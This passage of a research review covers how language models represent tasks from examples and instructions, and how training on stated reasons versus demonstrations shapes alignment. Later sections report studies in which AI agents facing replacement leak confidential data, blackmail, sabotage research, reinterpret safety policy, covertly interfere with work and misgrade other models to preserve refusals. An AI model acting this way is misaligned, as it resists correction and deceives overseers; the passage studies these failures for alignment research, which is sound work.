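If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" for Egypt from 4% to 10%, for example, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06.

Researchers can then add the function vector to the model's activity as it processes "Egypt →" without any examples, and the model will often answer "Cairo". Since the context contains no examples to copy from, function vectors are a plausible way for the model to represent a task separately from its examples. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the vectors tend to be active only at key positions in a text, such as the colon before an answer.

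### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head both an induction score and a function-vector score. For the induction score, they repeated a random sequence and measured how strongly the head attended to the word that had followed the current one the first time. The function-vector score was the causal effect described above.

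The top 2% of attention heads by function-vector score were mostly different from the top 2% by induction score. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five they shared 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, as the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This relationship had complicated earlier experiments because disabling the best induction heads also disabled some heads that carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind while sparing the top heads of the other kind, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads hurt it substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered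 about equally.

Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th word of a text than the 50th. On a version of that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest of Yin and Steinhardt's models.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may help models learn a more effective mechanism.

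The experiment identifies which heads the models need, but it doesn't show how those heads extend a task to unfamiliar cases. A model can succeed at tasks such as finding antonyms either by following a rule or by relying on similarity to examples. The results therefore don't establish that larger models rely less on similarity, though that would fit Chan and colleagues' finding that larger models are more rule-based.

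### Vectors from instructions

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model represents a task the same way when it reads an instruction as when it sees demonstrations. The researchers adapted the extraction procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", using about 50 simple tasks. A larger model wrote many instructions for each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best.

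An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the researchers needed other uninformative prompts for comparison. They used three kinds: sequences of words about as probable as the instruction, passages of ordinary text, and instructions for different tasks. All three led to similar choices of attention heads, and the researchers averaged the results.

Adding an instruction vector raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But instructions and demonstrations mostly involved different attention heads. The top 20 heads for each had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

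This is less overlap than we would expect from a shared mechanism, but much more than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model has 672 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share an average of 20 × 20 ÷ 672, or about 0.6. The average for the larger model, which has 1,024 heads, would be about 0.4. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe the mechanisms as partly overlapping.

Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which is consistent with their carrying different information. But for some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from the intervention being stronger.

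The researchers also mixed the two forms. They took the heads they had identified with instructions and built a vector from those heads' activity during demonstrations. They then did the reverse, using the demonstration heads' activity during instructions. Both mixtures did worse than the ordinary vectors, but the first usually lost less accuracy. The instruction heads apparently also help a little with demonstrations, more than the demonstration heads help with instructions.

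Instruction vectors also depended on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 family, demonstration vectors worked at every stage of training. Instruction vectors improved after training on sample conversations and again after training on preferences between replies, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. In Camassa and Shiller's conflict tests on a later OLMo model, preference training also helped and the final stage added nothing.

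In three models, giving the original text predictor an instruction vector from the finished assistant substantially raised its accuracy. Those predictors could evidently carry out the tasks once they had the vector, but were worse than the assistants at producing one from an instruction.

For the email assistant, this suggests that the instruction "escalate outside mail" and a set of examples showing the same policy may affect its behaviour through partly separate mechanisms. That could help explain why one doesn't automatically override the other. But the tasks in the experiment were simple, and none had an instruction that conflicted with the examples. Davidson and colleagues also note that a common representation might exist in a form their method doesn't detect.

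### Symbol-like processing of abstract rules

Some attention heads process abstract rules. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B on sequences of three random words that followed one of two patterns. In ABA the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. After two examples, the model completed a third sequence correctly 95% of the time. Each sequence used new words, so the model couldn't copy the answer from an example.

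The researchers identified three stages:

- In early layers, some heads represent a word by its role, A or B, depending on which other word in the sequence it repeats.
- In middle layers, other heads predict which role comes next.
- In later layers, a third group finds the word that has this role in the current sequence and outputs it.

To separate roles from words, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word ended an example but had role A in one prompt and role B in the other. Patching activity from one prompt into the other shifted the model towards the answer that the first prompt's pattern required. Disabling the top heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero. Disabling less relevant heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when the researchers disabled almost all of them.

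Across the model's heads, the score for the middle stage correlated at 0.82 with the function-vector score but at only 0.13 with the induction score. This is the best evidence that function vectors can carry something like a rule. However, the heads' outputs weren't perfectly abstract, since they retained traces of the particular words. The words were also random, so similarity between them could not indicate the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use a rule in that situation, but not that it prefers rules when similarity would also give an answer.

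In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the same two patterns, but let some words appear only in role A and others only in role B. When every word had a fixed role, a network could answer by remembering which words usually went where instead of applying the abstract rule. All the networks answered almost perfectly on prompts like those in training.

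To find out how the networks did it, Li and Webb averaged the activity for each pattern at the word that completes the example. They then took a new prompt's activity, subtracted the average for its pattern, and added the average for the other pattern. If the network represented the pattern separately from the words, this should make it give the other pattern's answer. It did so 98% of the time when words had no fixed roles, but almost never when all of them did. Li and Webb also tested networks with the words' usual roles reversed. Networks trained on 100 words with fixed roles failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary passed.

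Varied training made the abstract solution more likely. With 100 words and no fixed roles, the intervention changed the answer 5% of the time after training on two patterns, and 95% after training on ten. Some networks with small vocabularies developed the abstract solution long after they had become accurate. Even networks without attention heads could develop it. So neither a network's accuracy nor the presence of attention heads shows whether it has learned a rule.

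### A lookup that can behave like a rule

The opposite case is a mechanism that looks up examples but produces rule-like answers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences. The prompts contained up to 12 examples with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones.

At each label, heads in the middle layers store the class of the sentence before it. When a new sentence arrives, heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored ones and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao call the second group "readers" and describe them as induction heads that match on a class instead of a word. For prompts of a fixed length, this expression approximately describes the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching examples:

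share = n e^L ÷ (n e^L + (N − n) + r)

Here n of the N examples match, L measures how strongly the head favours a match, and r accounts for attention to the rest of the prompt. The expression closely resembles the generalized context model, as does the formula for Nguyen and Reddy's single attention head. With constants fitted on 12 examples, it also predicted attention when each class had only one example, but it failed for prompts with 18 examples.

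Gao and Gao found no step that resembled fitting a rule. The models could use only classes they already represented in a readily available form. They never learned to label words by whether the number of letters was odd or even, no matter how many examples they saw. When the researchers inserted a signal for the missing class by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

Yet the lookup depended almost entirely on the sentence's class. The model's preference for the correct label fell sharply when Gao and Gao replaced an example's sentence with one from the other class but kept its label, and barely changed when the new sentence came from the same class. By Dasgupta and colleagues' definition, a system that decides new cases by a single feature is near the rule end of the continuum, even if it finds the answer by searching through examples. However, the incidental features in these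 sentences varied freely, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do with a withheld combination of features.

### Components that oppose each other

Several influences can affect an answer at the same time. Gao and Gao tested this with real words as labels, such as "animal" and "food". They swapped the labels so that the examples supported one label and the word's meaning supported the other. They measured each influence in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7.

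| Qwen3 model | Influence of the examples | Influence of the words' meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The two effects cancelled out in the smallest model, while the examples clearly had the stronger effect in the largest. All four models had the same kinds of component, in different strengths. These included heads the researchers call "brakes", which suppress certain labels, especially the most recent one. Disabling 24 brakes in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly tripled its average preference for the correct label, but also left it biased towards whichever label came last.

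In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers, from which they had to infer a rule such as "A if the sum is more than 7". Some of the attention heads that responded to the task supported the correct label, while others suppressed it. Disabling the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, with the largest gain from 54.6% to 61.4%.

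In that model, disabling the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25, disabling the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29, and disabling both had almost no effect. A researcher who disabled the whole group might have concluded that these heads didn't matter. The models weren't good at the task, so the exact balance may be different in models that do it well.

Both experiments show that an answer can depend on a balance between components, so a model need not have a single way of using its context. Neither directly tests literal copying against a function vector. Gao and Gao put the examples in conflict with the meanings of words, and Wang studied heads that all respond to the task.

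### Copying and varied replies

Copying could explain why most models resisted contrary examples better when the replies varied. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* that each time two words occur together in a text, a model becomes more likely to follow the first with the second. After enough repetitions of "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B would follow "Answer is" with "A" rose from 3% to almost 100%. The effect was strongest for neighbouring words, but also occurred when other words came between them. When different words follow the same word, they compete as continuations, so varied replies may be copied less.

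In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, the marker that opens the assistant's turn cues a copying head to attend to the first words of earlier replies. Suppose the head divides 60% of its attention evenly among the first words of 20 replies. If they all begin with "EU", that word gets the full 60%. If the replies are French sentences with 20 different openings, each opening gets only 3%. The replies are still all in French, but the model needs a more abstract representation to continue that pattern.

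Yin and Steinhardt's results fit this account, because induction heads had little effect on tasks where the answers varied. Llama 3.3's behavior doesn't fit, because the model was less influenced by single repeated words than by varied sentences. Mechanisms that strongly suppress recently repeated words might explain this, but nobody appears to have looked for them in that model.

This account still lacks a direct causal test. Yan and colleagues and Camassa and Shiller changed the text that models read but didn't alter the models' induction heads. A direct test would disable those heads while a model reads the contrary replies. If copying is responsible, models that had given in to those replies should then follow the instruction much more often when the replies repeat "EU", but only slightly more often when the replies are varied French sentences.

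Simple patterns can also override the content of examples. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama3-8B pairs of numbers, each with one of two made-up labels. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model gave every pair it was asked to label the next label in the pattern, whatever the numbers were, even if the prompt already showed the correct label for that pair. A developer who alternates examples of answered and escalated messages might cause a similar failure.

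### From mechanism to mode

A function vector works without the examples, but it isn't necessarily a rule, because it is a sum of averages, which can retain features that a rule would ignore. Suppose a vector for the email assistant contains one weight for the sender and one for the attachment. Each weight measures how consistently that feature occurred with escalation in the examples, from −1 if it always occurred with answering to 1 if it always occurred with escalating.

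The assistant answered inside messages with and without attachments, and escalated an outside message without one. The sender predicted the action all three times, so its weight is 1. For the attachment, an example scores 1 if it fits the pattern "escalate messages with attachments and answer the rest", and −1 if it breaks that pattern. One example fits and two don't, so the average is −0.33:

| Example | Sender agrees with action | Attachment agrees with escalation |
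|---|---|---|
| Inside, attachment: answered | 1 | −1 |
| Inside, no attachment: answered | 1 | 1 |
| Outside, no attachment: escalated | 1 | −1 |
| **Average weight** | **1** | **−0.33** |

The support for escalating an outside message is 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 without an attachment and 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, or half as much, with one. If the vector contained the rule that only the sender matters, the weights would be 1 and 0, and the support would be the same for both messages. Both vectors are compact and work after the examples are removed.

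Real function vectors retain irrelevant features. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same concepts from English examples, French examples and multiple-choice questions. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B read a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation, then responded to "salty". Without an added vector, it favoured the French translation. The researchers then added an antonym vector. The table shows which continuations gained most, in percentage points.

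| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | Beginnings of two French antonyms, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The researchers built the concept vectors from heads whose activity was similar for the same concept across formats. These heads were almost entirely different from the function-vector heads. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but usually had a smaller effect when the format matched. A model can therefore contain an abstract representation of a task without mainly relying on it. More examples may help, since *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that representations depended less on format as the number of examples in the prompt grew.

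Confavreux and colleagues found that after training on the number pairs, the model's activity in the middle layers separated into two groups, one for each label. When the same examples were in the prompt, the activity stayed different for different inputs. This difference may not explain why Chan and colleagues' transformers generalized by rule from their weights and by similarity from context, because a model needn't use every feature it retains. Gao and Gao's models had the whole sentence available and still relied almost entirely on its class. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that finding information about a task in a model's activity doesn't show which parts of the concept the model has recovered, or whether it has added irrelevant ones.

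The separate attention heads for instructions and demonstrations also don't show that the model has one mode for rules and another for similarity, since both sets of heads could apply rules or both could rely on similarity. Davidson and colleagues studied where the model gets its goal, and they didn't vary the test cases in a way that would reveal how it applies that goal to new cases.

### An intervention that could decide

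A better test would transplant a function vector and try it on a withheld combination, as in the partial exposure test. It could use Chan and colleagues' coloured shapes, with red triangles and red squares named "hib", blue squares named "fep", and blue triangles withheld. Researchers would extract the vector from many prompts that contain only the first three kinds of object, even in the final question, so that blue triangles couldn't influence it.

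They would then add the vector to prompts in which the same names appear with shuffled objects, so that the model has the possible names but no information about how to use them. They would compare its answers for blue squares and blue triangles. If the vector carries the rule that only colour matters, it should raise the probability of "fep" about equally for both. If it carries an average of the examples, it should raise that probability less for blue triangles, as in the email calculation. If it doesn't raise the probability even for blue squares, the transplant has failed and the result for triangles means little.

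A second vector, extracted from prompts with only red triangles and blue squares, would measure the model's existing preference for colour or shape. A third, extracted from the instruction "name objects by colour", would show whether a goal generalizes differently when it is stated in an instruction than when it is inferred from examples. The researchers should also swap the roles of colour and shape.

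Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a function vector for understanding negation to unseen negated sentences, without examples in the prompt. Li and Webb combined an intervention on average activity with a test that reversed the words' usual roles, but they used small networks trained only for that task.

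Transplanting a vector shows what it can do, but doesn't show how much the model relies on it when the examples are present. To measure that, the researchers would also need to disable the function-vector heads, and separately the heads that look up examples, while the model reads the original prompt. Suppose the model responds the same way to blue squares and blue triangles when given the transplanted vector, but the intact model is less confident about the triangles when it reads the original prompt. If disabling the lookup heads removes that difference, the model has a rule and its memory of the examples is interfering with it, much as familiar animals misled the people in Allen and Brooks's experiment.

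## Training on examples compared with training on stated reasons

Prompt experiments usually change the examples or add an instruction that conflicts with them. They seldom keep the examples the same and change only the principle behind them, as some training experiments from 2026 do. If two models differ only in the explanation they learned before training on identical demonstrations, and they then act differently in new situations, the demonstrations alone can't have determined the goal.

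These experiments tested what models learn in their weights rather than what they learn from context. Chan and colleagues' small transformers generalized differently from information in weights than from information in context, so a reason that works in training might not work when a developer writes it in a prompt.

### Two explanations for the same cheeses

Developers usually pretrain a model on general text, then fine-tune it on examples of the desired behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the two. They took a model spec, like the one OpenAI publishes, generated many documents discussing its requirements and the reasons for them, and trained the model on those documents.

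Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec explaining the preferences by affordability and another explaining them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

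The two models generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. To check whether the documents alone could have taught these values, the researchers also tested models trained on the documents and then given only general instruction training. Those models showed the values less strongly, so the cheese examples evidently strengthened whichever value the documents had connected with them.

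This rules out an exemplar-based learner that compares new cases with its examples using a fixed weight for each feature, but not one whose attention can shift between features. Suppose a model has stored a cheap American cheese labeled "liked" and an expensive foreign cheese labeled "disliked", and must now label a cheap foreign car. If each mismatch in price, origin or type of product multiplies similarity by 0.2, the car is equally similar to both cheeses, and the model labels it "liked" half the time. If documents about affordability shift the model's attention so that a mismatch in price multiplies similarity by 0.02 and any other mismatch by 0.8, it labels the car "liked" 98% of the time. Documents about America would shift its attention to origin instead and reduce the figure to 2%.

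Such a learner still needs fairly abstract features. A cheese and an opinion about trade policy share almost nothing except a connection with America, so the model must represent that connection in a form that applies to both.

### From conversations to an agent facing replacement

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent chooses a harmful action to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model is a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data.

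The spec for this experiment explained why fear of termination can distort a model's judgment, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were conversations with one question and one answer, unlike the test. The comparison method used only demonstrations, with written reasoning before each answer, as in the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

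| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning (comparison method) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5 and a smaller one for Qwen3. The documents and demonstrations worked better together than either did alone. The documents also helped when the demonstrations left out the written reasoning, and that combination still beat the comparison method on both models.

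In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), Claude Opus wrote the reasoning and answers that Qwen3-32B learned from. These applied the spec's outlook to a range of questions, so the demonstrations already expressed some of the principles, and the comparison doesn't fully separate examples from reasons. The documents still added something, but they also gave the model 41 million more tokens of text on the subject.

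*Shared SFT Lessons* also points out that Li, Wichers and colleagues reported no capability tests for these models. Such tests matter because a model that has become worse at using email would also leak fewer files. When a Google DeepMind team adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, its early attempts often severely damaged the model's abilities, and the team had to distinguish models that declined to use a tool from models that could no longer use it.

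More demonstrations could partly replace the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, and models trained on the documents did better at every number tested. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same performance. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer if they did. But with the largest sets of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 almost never misbehaved, whether or not it had been trained on the documents.

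This convergence may mean that enough demonstrations with reasoning convey the principle by themselves, in which case the documents only make learning it more efficient. It may instead mean that the test became too easy to show a remaining difference, a possibility Li, Wichers and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran each size only once.

### Prescriptions, reasons and subrules

Developers disagree about how much a spec should explain. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a document that sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models and the reasons for them. Someone who favours explicit rules might reply that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that more detailed rules would cover more cases.

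Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the models trained on the same amount of text for all three.

In this experiment, a "rule" is a written prescription and has little to do with rule-based generalization. The reasons are the more abstract part of these specs. If a rule forbids the email agent to disclose confidential files, a subrule might forbid disclosing them to a journalist, which covers one kind of case, much as an example would. A reason might be that the company must be able to trust an agent that disagrees with the company's decisions. This reason also covers deleting files or delaying a message about the agent's replacement.

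Both the reasons and the subrules reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. The study gives separate figures for policy misuse, a failure in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons were much more effective against policy misuse on Qwen2.5, but Qwen3 had little room to improve. Reasons should also be best at preventing this kind of failure, because a model that knows a rule's purpose is less able to twist its wording. The success of the subrules suggests that coverage matters too. A learner that relied on similarity would benefit from subrules about nearby cases, and one that inferred a principle could use them to rule out wrong principles.

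### Good conduct with and without explanations

Anthropic has used related methods on its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 using three tests in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI didn't act unethically. For a second set, they added instructions to the prompt when generating responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. The AI behaved well in every example in both sets, but in the second it more often discussed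 its ethical reasons.

In a third, quite different set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI doesn't have to act itself. For instance, the user could reach a goal by getting around some form of oversight.

| Training data | Amount | Average misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None of these sets | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good conduct | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, good conduct with ethical reasons | about 29M tokens | about 3% |
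| Near-copies with ethical reasons, larger set | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | 3M tokens | about 1% |

These results are hard to explain by superficial similarity. The first set showed the right action in situations almost identical to the tests, yet it removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. The advice set looked much less like the tests but matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data. When the researchers cut all the sets to 8,000 conversations, some repeated measurements gave similar results, so the number of examples probably doesn't explain the difference.

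The model trained on the advice also did better on a general assessment of misaligned behaviour than models trained on either amount of near-copies. Anthropic found a similar limit when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies. The model's blackmail rate fell close to zero, but in situations far from the training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. An exemplar-based learner would likewise improve mainly on cases near its examples.

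Some other results suggest that irrelevant features still mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, although a name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. The model may have treated the scenario as a story about some other AI. In another experiment, the researchers added varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary safety training conversations. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests. The tool descriptions may have helped by making the training look more like the tests, or by keeping the model from learning a wrong rule such as "be careful in conversations without tools".

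### Reasons or better responses

A general improvement in the responses, rather than the added reasons, could explain the drop from 15% to 3%. The researchers generated new responses under better instructions instead of adding reasons to the original ones, and the new responses may have been more thoughtful, more honest or better written in other ways.

The original responses also contained some reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues print, the AI rejects sabotage partly because sabotage would compromise its integrity. The corresponding response from the improved set discusses ethical obligations at more length. The experiment therefore compares more reasoning with less, so the measured effect of reasons could be too small.

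Results on the advice data suggest that quality matters more. A model first wrote each response with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response. Without the final rewrite, misalignment was 19%, not much below the original 22%. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misalignment only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

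Responses written to follow the constitution presumably gave some reasons before the rewrite. If so, giving reasons wasn't enough. The rewrite may have helped by supplying better reasons, changing the advice, or removing habits unrelated to ethics. Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering responses with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's ordinary training, but this worked even less well than checking for good conduct. So quality as that model scored it can't explain the improvement, although they believe the model was poorly suited to such scenarios.

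In the cheese experiment, both models learned from exactly the same responses, so response quality can't explain why one came to favour affordability and the other came to favour America. This makes the experiment better evidence that reasons affect generalization, even though *Teaching Claude Why* used stronger models and studied more serious behaviour. A comparable experiment on misalignment would keep the best responses and delete only the ethical reasoning.

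### Similarity between values

If training on advice can change how an agent treats its own replacement, the two situations must share something that the model represents. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models to follow one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution at a time, then checked how the training affected the others.

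Researchers trained four base models on each of 49 values in two ways. The first method used 4,000 pairs of replies per value, with one reply in each pair clearly fitting the value better. The second used generated examples that followed the value. The researchers then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. If training on one value raises how often a model acts on another from 60% to 80%, the transfer score is 0.5, because the training closed half of the remaining gap to 100%.

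Liu and colleagues then asked whether they could have predicted these scores from the similarity between values. They measured similarity in the wording of the values' descriptions and in the models' internal activity. For one internal measure, they compared a model's average activity for responses that support a value with its activity for responses that oppose it.

Similarity between the descriptions of values barely predicted transfer, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between examples of behaviour predicted it better, but less well than the internal measures, the best of which reached 0.45. So training on one value may not affect another with a similar description, but may affect one with a quite different description.

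This could be exemplar-based generalization at an abstract level. The generalized context model does not require features to be visible, like colour. Here the features would be patterns of the language model's internal activity, and the effects of training on one value would spread to other values in proportion to their similarity.

A rule could produce the same correlation, however. For example, honesty and openness about mistakes might both depend on a principle against misleading people, so training on either one could strengthen the principle and thereby affect the other. If transfer depends on similarity, it should decline gradually as values become less similar, whereas a shared principle should produce strong transfer to every value it covers and little to the rest. A correlation of 0.45 is too loose to distinguish these patterns.

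Transfer was also partly one-sided, which a symmetrical measure of similarity can't capture. Liu and colleagues calculated that the best possible symmetrical measure would have a correlation of only 0.89 with transfer. This is less symmetrical than it may appear, because the same calculation gives about 0.71 for a table of random numbers. A figure of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between transfer from one value to another and transfer in the opposite direction. Some of the difference between directions may be noise, and some could arise because a broad value covers a narrow one but not the reverse, which would fit a hierarchy of principles better than a simple distance.

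Fine-tuning on harmful examples provides evidence against the idea that models learn one general rule, such as "behave badly". Li, Dai and colleagues extracted the change in internal activity that accompanied misbehaviour in several fine-tuned models. The changes from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The score for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code change from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4% to 15%. If both models had learned the same general rule, removing the change should have made such answers less common.

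Similarity between values may also affect how well a model resists contrary examples in its context. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then added a reply that violated those values to the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models trained on values with similar internal representations resisted better (a correlation of 0.43), but similarity between the values' descriptions showed no significant relationship. This is one of the few results that connect what a model learned in its weights with how much it follows an example in its prompt.

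### Meaning and wording

A stated context can also limit how far a trait spreads. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on examples of an unwanted trait, together with a prompt that asked for that trait. The models then showed the trait less when the prompt was absent. This worked only if the prompt's meaning fitted the trait, which suggests that the models did more than associate the trait with arbitrary words.

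But models don't always interpret such a context correctly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word for a quarantine setting and fine-tuned a model on risky advice under prompts containing that word. Later prompts that mentioned quarantine made the model misbehave more, and prompts that negated the quarantine statement often had the same effect. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. A model that relied on similar wording would make this mistake, but one that understood the boundary would have behaved well under the negated prompts.

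The Google DeepMind team had a related failure with examples that each seemed reasonable. To get Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the team trained it on many conversations in which it did so. Gemini then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Gopher had made nearly the same mistake with ten dialogues in its prompt. According to the team, if X is present in nearly every example, data in the form "if X, then Y" teaches a model to always do Y.

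*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that in harmful training, too, models can't learn when *not* to generalize without sufficiently diverse examples. In both cases, the data don't show where the trait should stop. A stated reason could set that boundary, since "ask when the answer depends on something you don't know" doesn't apply to 1 + 1. The Google DeepMind team got better results from a document that explained when to set a trait aside, but it didn't test the effect of that explanation separately.

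### How far the effects extend

Other companies' results are more mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested a different kind of document on a model about the size of o4-mini. The documents, taken from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), describe fictional AIs choosing between a good and a bad action and explain why they avoided the alternative. One copy of the model was trained on about 340 million tokens in which the AIs chose well, another on the same amount of text in which they chose badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training.

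The three models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly less similar to the training documents. In conversations, the two models trained on documents about AIs mostly behaved alike, and the one trained on documents about bad conduct did better on one benchmark. Average scores on agentic tests didn't differ significantly.

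The effect fades with distance from the training data, as we would expect if models generalize by similarity. OpenAI's training differed from that in *Model Spec Midtraining*, so this is not a failed replication. OpenAI's documents described the choices of fictional AIs rather than the principles of the model itself, and no demonstrations of those principles followed. Li, Wichers and colleagues needed both documents and demonstrations for their best results. OpenAI lists documents about a model's own spec among the options it hadn't tried.

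The later training also differed. Kutasov and colleagues also used fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, combined with documents about Claude's constitution, and reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's rewarded success at mathematics, coding and reasoning and included no safety training. Later training on tasks where the principles never matter may weaken their effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether such effects survive later training.

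The closest independent study, from Google DeepMind, gives clearer support for demonstrations than for documents. Fine-tuning on conversations that displayed the wanted traits helped on all four alignment tests, and midtraining on documents helped on most of them. The early midtrained models could list the traits they were supposed to have before they reliably acted on them, so knowing a principle evidently isn't enough for a model to apply it. The demonstrations came from a model that had the relevant trait descriptions in its prompt, so they may have conveyed some of the principles too.

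Training without a separate stage for teaching reasons can also generalize widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This weakens the claim in *Teaching Claude Why* that demonstrating good behaviour is insufficient. Realistic and varied practice may let a model infer the principle without anyone stating it.

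Models that have learned principles can still apply them in ways their developers don't want. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures in new simulated jobs. Models from several companies interfered with work they objected to on ethical grounds, usually openly but sometimes in secret. When asked to grade another model's conduct, some Claude models gave a wrong grade if the correct one would have trained future models to stop refusing harmful requests. They did this much less often when the consequences were reversed, even though the conduct and correct grade were the same. Claude's constitution calls for raising concerns or declining in such situations.

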